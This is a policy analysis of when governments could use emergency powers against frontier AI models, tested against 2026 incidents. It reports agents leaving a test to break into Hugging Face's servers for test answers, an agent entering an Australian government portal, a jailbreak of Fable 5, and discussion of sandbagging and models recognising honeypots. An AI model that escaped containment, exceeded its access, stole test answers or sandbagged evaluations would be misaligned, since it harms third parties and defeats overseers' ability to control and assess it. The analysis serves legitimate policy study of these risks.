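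Harms from AI can be continuous, rather than events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as distorting a user's sense of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure shows how many people a chatbot harmed, but both describe ongoing risks, and an emergency declared because such risks exist would never end.

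Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises the alarm when they exceed a set limit. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. Before anyone could set sensible limits, companies would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. For now, each developer in effect decides for itself what level is normal.

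This approach would help an emergency law distinguish a sudden problem, such as a rate of harm that triples in the two weeks after a model update, from a slow one that ordinary legislation can handle. Its weakness is that it measures change from a baseline, so a rate that was already too high could stay there for years without setting off an alarm.

### The case for waiting

A model that is able to cause harm will not necessarily try to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. It suggests concentrating on where a system is used, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, which people can limit directly. A model with access to a power company's controls is far more dangerous than the same model on an isolated computer, and a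 test of ability alone does not show officials which situation they face. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one that would not work outside the laboratory.

Frontier models keep improving, so a trigger based on capability might go off with every major release. Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at Cato, argues that an administration hardly has a policy if it meets "every advance in AI capability with panic and heavier regulation".

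Kevin Frazier makes a narrower argument in a Cato Institute article about state governors. He wants them to have "objective, verifiable findings" before they use emergency powers, and these could come from a technical body independent of the company involved. He says that neither public anxiety nor a laboratory's internal warning should be enough without independent scrutiny. His example, AI disrupting the power grid, involves harm already under way, but his test does not strictly require harm, because an independent body could also verify that a model had a dangerous ability or that someone had stolen its weights.

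Frazier's caution makes most sense for broad powers. Many state laws let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property after declaring an emergency. An order to restrict one model for a few days would do much less damage if it turned out to be a mistake.

Vague definitions add to the risk of false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and they propose three degrees to clarify the term. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundaries are approximate, but the scale is useful for deciding when to trigger emergency powers. Ordinary authorities can handle most deviations, and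 nobody could respond to strict loss of control, so emergency powers have to take effect during bounded loss of control or just before it.

### Where the two cases fail

The point about intention is much weaker when the danger is misuse. A model can help people build biological weapons without any intention of its own, because a user can supply the intention. If millions of people can use the model and its safeguards do not work, officials have little reason to wait for evidence about its tendencies. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its release may be the last chance to act, and tests of its abilities before release could be the only evidence that comes in time.

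Waiting for harm does not always produce clearer evidence. After the October attacks in Japan, it was still uncertain how much AI had contributed. A controlled test may provide more evidence of what a particular model can do than a blackout does.

Waiting for confirmed harm can also use up most of the time available to respond. OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Ted Lieu's website. The attack did not cause mass casualties, but a model that had the same freedom, plus access to critical infrastructure, might have done far more damage before anyone could confirm the harm.

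The case for acting early also has a weak point, its requirement that severe harm be highly probable. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. An official estimating the probability of a catastrophe might therefore be able to defend almost any number.

An if-then commitment sets a threshold in advance and specifies who will do what when a model crosses it, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. But people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action. They add that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

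### Positions in between

One compromise is to require both a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defined a capability threshold as a level of ability at which existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk, so the company would need stronger ones. On that definition, crossing the threshold is an emergency only if the stronger safeguards are missing or fail.

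OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a stricter version. On 30 November 2026 they wrote that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", according to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*. The developer would have to prove its model safe enough, instead of the government having to prove it dangerous, as it must under an emergency power. This requirement would work better as a condition for continuing development than as an emergency trigger, because a developer's failure to demonstrate safety does not prove that anything urgent is happening.

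Another compromise is to match the measure to the evidence. An independently verified dangerous capability could justify reporting duties, outside inspection and tighter security. A failed safeguard or a near miss could justify temporary limits on the model. Only actual harm could justify a full shutdown.

Mengesha and colleagues offer some support for starting with mild measures. In a pilot exercise, they rated the capabilities a government would need in a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and working with other countries came first under nearly every set of priorities they tried, which suggests that governments could begin both before agreeing on how likely a crisis is. Containing a model already in use came first only when they counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright. They rated just 13 of 65 possible capabilities, each at most twice, and are not strongly committed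 to the ranking. They also found governments less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, so preparation for loss of control would need to begin earlier.

Reserving every severe measure for actual harm would be a mistake. If thieves were copying the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, officials would need strong powers immediately, because they could not undo the theft later. A better rule would also consider whether it is easier to reverse the effects of acting too early or too late. A company can restart a model after a short suspension, though its customers may lose money in the meantime.

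A different approach ties the trigger to the developer's own claims. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) would require companies to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours.

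Suppose a company claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is helping someone attack an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the company must report the event even if the attack fails. Its staff do not have to predict whether the event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm, as they would under an OECD definition.

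Nuclear regulation is similar. In 2024 an American utility reported that a plant's secondary containment, a barrier against the release of radiation, had been inoperable for eight hours, although nothing indicated that the reactor would melt down. Most such reports do not call for emergency action, and Ortega expects the same of many AI incidents. His definition therefore works better for deciding when the government must be told about a problem than when it may shut down a model.

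Ortega's proposal also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because they may have to report events that later weaken a claim. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. His proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would miss one that escaped during internal testing, though he says companies could write similar cases for internal use. He does not say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and a company could use that uncertainty to delay a report.

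## Can developers' own danger thresholds serve as triggers?

The largest AI developers have already set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in documents called safety frameworks. Each threshold comes with a test and a promised response. For example, a company might test whether each new model can break into well-protected computers without human help, and promise to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that can.

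OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning the company's response. A government that used the framework's thresholds as emergency triggers would give a company's internal plan legal consequences that the company did not design it to have.

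### How three companies define danger

OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High in cybersecurity might write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. A model would be rated Critical if it could find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems with no person involved, or if it could carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a goal. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

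Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel and more destructive ones. Another main threshold is a sustained doubling in the speed of the company's AI research. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

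The table compares the thresholds. OpenAI's entries on weapons and AI research come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and Google DeepMind's entries come from the September 2025 version of its own. Both companies occasionally revise these documents.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: meaningful help for novices making known weapons. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | CB-1: help with known weapons. CB-2: help with novel ones | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
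| Cyberattacks | High and Critical, as described above | Not covered by these three thresholds | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A sustained twofold speed-up | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a research team's work |

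The companies' thresholds for AI research are far apart. A model that tripled the pace of research would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase. Their cyber thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's Critical level describes a technical feat that testers can watch a model perform, while Google DeepMind's threshold also requires an estimate of how much extra harm attackers would do with the model's help. Two equally capable models from different companies could therefore get different ratings.

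The companies also define severe harm differently from the proposed laws. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's threshold starts at 50 people or $1 billion. A company could therefore honestly rate a model below its own top threshold even though the model already posed a risk the bill covers.

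### What happened with Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training, testing and use. Astra was not involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

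On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

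Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

Two days after the designation, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work. It judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software was supposed to catch what the model did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access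 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI's framework allows release if the safeguards are good enough, so the rating did not by itself mean there was an emergency. A law that used the rating as a trigger would have started an emergency on 1 September over a model that OpenAI considered safe to sell on 3 September. That emergency might also have had no natural end. By early December the newest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, and nobody can erase the industry's knowledge of how to build models like it.

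The rating could still be important evidence in an emergency. If thieves had copied Astra's weights in August, officials would have needed to know at once that the stolen model could attack well-protected systems by itself. The theft would not have changed the test results, but OpenAI's refusals, monitoring and access limits would not have protected anyone from the stolen copy.

OpenAI's safeguards may have worked as described, but OpenAI itself decided both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. A government that relied on the rating would also need a way to check the judgement about safeguards, because that judgement separated a product launch from a possible emergency.

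### How reliable are the measurements?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ because METR used different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

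In eight-hour working days, these figures are about a day and a half, nine days and nearly seven weeks. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it on the lowest figure and above it on the other two. Each way of scoring has sensible arguments behind it. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a way around the rules of a test may itself be a dangerous skill. A law would have to choose one method before anyone ran the test, or the company and the government would each choose the figure that suited them.

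Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from real use. A model might therefore do badly on a test of ability on purpose (known as sandbagging) and appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. It might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

The second doubt applies to OpenAI's own tests of Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built "honeypots", simulated tasks in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard problem. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better at respecting limits. That may be right, but a model that had learned to recognise honeypots would get the same score, and the announcement includes no result that would distinguish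 the two explanations.

Developers can also change their tests. OpenAI (2026) notes in the change log of Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that by 22 September it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its developer intends. It added Astra's results on the new versions. Updating a weak test is good practice, but officials making an emergency finding would need to record which version they relied on.

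Capability tests are still useful, because a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. When Astra's attack ran commands on a protected computer, it proved that the model was capable of doing so. If the attack had failed, the reason might have been that testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, or that the model didn't try. Officials could therefore act on a crossed threshold with some confidence, but they should not treat an uncrossed one as proof of safety.

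### Companies grade themselves

Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

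The argument is reasonable, and other developers face the same problem. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI says it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But if a company's promise depends on what its competitors do, a government cannot count on the company to keep it in an emergency, because competition could be most intense just when a pause is most needed.

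Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has done what it announced. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It still argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Companies' reports about thresholds would be easier to believe if false ones carried a similar legal risk.

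Turning developers' thresholds into legal triggers would make their self-grading less reliable. OpenAI volunteered its doubts about Astra on 7 August, and the main consequence was a delay that it controlled. If the same announcement had allowed the government to shut the model down, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait for more tests, or to decide that the evidence fell just short of Critical. It could also have raised the threshold in the next version of its framework. Leaving a rating to the company therefore makes less sense as the consequences of that rating become more serious.

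### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both published essays about capability thresholds on 30 November. They agreed that a company should have to improve safety before crossing certain thresholds, but disagreed about who should enforce this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and "pacing the frontier". Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic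 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Under the last element of Amodei's plan, the government could block the training or use of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei suggests no values for them in his essay. He wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. His plan is much broader than the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said on social media that he agreed with much of the essay but did not expect Anthropic to lobby for it, Common Dreams reports.

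In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold, and this requirement would become a shared industry standard. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and does not settle where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

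OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity alongside other tests, and calls it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. The model assigns some probability *p* to each correct next word or word fragment. The average of −ln *p* over a long text is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

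Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that researchers can track over many generations of models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But he notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could have the same perplexity but very different abilities to attack a computer network. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity might help a government decide which models to test closely, but it would be a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

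Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise a more basic objection to Amodei's plan. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case could give unsafe development "a stamp of approval". Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

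Westover and Sheffield's objection applies most strongly to using a test to clear a model as safe, and less when a model has already demonstrated a dangerous ability, as Astra did. Caps on computing power, like Sanders's proposed pause, would not help officials deal with a dangerous model that already exists.

### What a government would need

A government would need common definitions that companies could not rewrite before it relied on capability thresholds. Each definition would have to specify both the ability and the test for it, including which tools the model gets, how long it can work, whether its safeguards are on, and how testers score cheating. These details can change the result. For example, OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect the special access it planned for defenders rather than the version most customers use. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states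 can exceed, so California might choose a lower threshold than the federal government. That would be manageable if both used the same test.

Testers independent of the company would have to repeat the most important results. They would need access to the model before the company started using it widely internally, and with its safeguards off, because a refusal can hide an ability. Such testing also carries risks. When OpenAI announced that government agencies and outside organisations would test Astra, it also promised its testing partners security controls for the more dangerous work. An agency that could not protect a Critical model from theft should not hold a copy.

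Companies would also need a legal duty to report a crossing, with penalties for false or late reports. California's SB 53 requires companies to report certain incidents, but a model can cross a threshold in a test without causing one. The duty should begin when a company can no longer rule out a crossing, since waiting for certainty would have given officials 25 days less notice in Astra's case. The report could trigger independent testing and tighter security without an emergency declaration. OpenAI's voluntary announcement came 27 days before Astra's release, but a less open company might have told officials nothing until release day.

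## Which 2026 events would have met the proposed criteria?

Few AI incidents of 2026 would clearly have met any of the proposed triggers. In June the US government restricted two Anthropic models based on disputed evidence of a dangerous capability. OpenAI agents entered an Australian government portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July, and other companies' models got into outside systems during evaluations. Public accounts of these events report no deaths and no losses close to the thresholds in the proposed laws, so only a trigger that can be met before harm occurs could have applied.

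### The June order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The department relied on export-control law, not a new emergency declaration.

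The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. This was evidence of what the model could do, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

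The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. The company says that officials gave it only verbal evidence. Gizmodo reports that Commerce's letter did not mention cybersecurity and gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply.

Commerce eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The new letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, exempted the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. A list of approved users is much easier to apply than a nationality test, and if Commerce had started with a list, those defenders might not have lost access for two weeks.

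On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

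### Was the order justified?

The government says Anthropic ignored a serious danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused to fix anything.

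Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. Every other model it tested on the same tasks could produce the same attack demonstration, including several of its own older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, new releases would essentially stop.

An independent test could have settled the main dispute, whether the jailbreak gave users abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has published more evidence than the government, but it ran the comparison itself and had a product to defend. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see how the old safeguards justified a worldwide cutoff. Officials later lifted the controls, but that does not settle the dispute,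 because they may have decided either that the new filter removed a real danger or that they had overestimated the danger.

Outside lawyers disagreed about the government's authority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Commerce's letter.

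Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the letter, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for all foreign nationals. Fable 5's users receive answers to their prompts but never the model itself, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company named Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

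The strongest defence of the Fable 5 order is that officials who fear a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop access first and settle the technical argument later, a view set out in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. This could justify a cutoff of a few days. It is less convincing for the 18 days the order lasted, because testers can compare models much faster than that.

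Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says whether the decision was wise depends on how serious the flaw was. He objects that the government improvised with laws Congress had not written for AI and gave the company no due process.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have supported the order. A person got around the safeguards, and nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown.

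Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on the disputed facts. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this help was. Lutnick would also have had to follow the bill's notice and hearing rules, but the cutoff might not have ended any sooner, since a provisional order can last 45 days. Anthropic's draft would have required a judge's approval first, and California officials would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat.

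### The attack on Hugging Face

On the weekend of 11 July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) named the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

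The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since accepted that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

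Law enforcement learned of the attack before anyone knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that the company had reported the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

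OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts could be right, because the team may have found it after the FBI heard about it from someone else. According to Willison's timeline (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach and said so publicly the next day.

The federal government responded mildly when OpenAI's models broke into a real company. A White House official said in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. OpenAI itself deactivated the research prototype, and in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The federal government issued no public order comparable to the one that cut off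 two Anthropic models over a jailbreak with no known victim.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered it?

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but they had not written it in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had announced anything. The timing may explain why the bill fits the case poorly.

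The main obstacle is the bill's exclusion for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Fox News concludes that the attack would "probably not" have triggered the bill, because the models were in a structured test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also says the attack might not qualify.

The opposite reading is that a test ends when the agents leave the test environment. OpenAI had authorised them to attack practice targets, and Hugging Face's servers were not among those targets. The draft that the U.S. House of Representatives posted partly supports this reading, because it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and nobody was controlling the environment once the agents were on another company's servers.

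But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the controlled-environment requirement applies only to red-teaming, so the exclusion covers other tests wherever they take place. A judge might read the exclusion more narrowly because the sponsors cite this attack, but a Secretary of Homeland Security would not want the question to be unsettled during an emergency. Congress could fix the problem by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

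It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the research prototype. The bill applies only to companies that make "such technology" available to others and earned enough from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, an unreleased prototype could never qualify, and neither could most new models in their first year on sale. If it means large AI models in general, OpenAI qualifies because of its other products, and the prototype is covered as long as it cost enough to develop. The second reading makes more sense of the bill, but the wording allows both.

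Even without these problems, the attack might not count as a "loss-of-control scenario", because the bill's definition requires that a model pursue a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI says its models were intensely focused on solving the test. It had given them that goal, but had not intended the method they used. The Secretary could reply that stealing the answers was a goal in itself, and that the agents had disobeyed restrictions in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of such a scenario.

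The other proposals have no such testing exclusion. The FRONTIER Act applies to a company's internal use of a model, and the agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Commerce Secretary would still have had to find a material risk of mass casualties or very large losses. He might have argued that agents capable of such an attack could break into a hospital next, though their narrow focus on test answers would have weakened his case. He could also have received evidence from outside auditors, who must refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to him within 72 hours, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-author.

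California's plan fits the attack best, because a serious risk of losing control of a model could meet its criteria by itself. But if the final law applied only to companies that refuse to contain their models, OpenAI's cooperation would probably have kept the state from issuing an order.

A trigger based on OpenAI's own ratings would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave no model its Critical cyber rating until September, so neither of the models that broke in had it at the time.

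### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case has the longest known delay between an intrusion and a government learning of it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal in June, but the company did not tell the Australian authorities until September. Hindustan Times reports that Bernie Sanders called the intrusion the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government.

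The Kill Switch Act might apply more easily here than in the Hugging Face case. The agent was carrying out a research task, so the bill's exclusion for structured tests would not apply unless the task was such a test. The Secretary could argue that the agent had exceeded its authority in a high-stakes context. The bill does not require an incident to happen in the United States, so he could order an American company to act over a breach abroad.

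By September, though, the Secretary could have ordered little, because his response must be proportionate to the "immediacy" of the incident and the intrusion was months old. He could perhaps have required OpenAI to restrict similar agents if they still had the same fault. The bill also would not have helped Australia learn of the breach sooner, because companies would have to report to the Secretary but not to the victim.

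The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would almost certainly not have applied, since access to non-public statistics files is far less serious than mass casualties. California officials would have had to show a serious risk of losing control, and a single case of an agent exceeding its permissions is weak evidence that people could not stop it.

### Breaches during other companies' evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu stresses that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, while Anthropic's models had internet access that an outside vendor should not have given them. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

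The difference matters for a trigger based on loss of control. If a model attacks a real company because people connected it to the internet by mistake, it may be doing what its testers asked, but against the wrong target. The victim suffers the same intrusion, but the event is stronger evidence of the developer's carelessness than of the model's willingness to ignore limits. Better supervision of vendors might be a more suitable response than a shutdown order.

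Lieu treated these breaches as further reason to pass his bill, saying on 6 August that advanced models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But the breaches happened during evaluations, so the testing exclusion could keep them outside the bill as well. The same would apply if a model from Google or any other developer entered an outside system during a structured test.

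According to Anthropic's review, at least one Claude model had apparently already broken into an outside company when Commerce cut off Fable 5 in June over a disputed jailbreak. The break-in was stronger evidence of danger than the Amazon report, but neither Anthropic nor the government knew about it at the time.

### The cases against the triggers

The table applies each trigger to the facts that are now public, whether or not officials knew them at the time.

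| Trigger | June order | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Other evaluation breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (Kill Switch Act) | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber rating | Not applicable | No | No such rating in June | Not applicable |
| Loss of control (Kill Switch Act) | No | Disputed, because of the testing exclusion | Possibly, if the task was not a test | Probably not |
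| Risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in losses (FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft) | Only if the government's account is right | Arguable | No | Unlikely |
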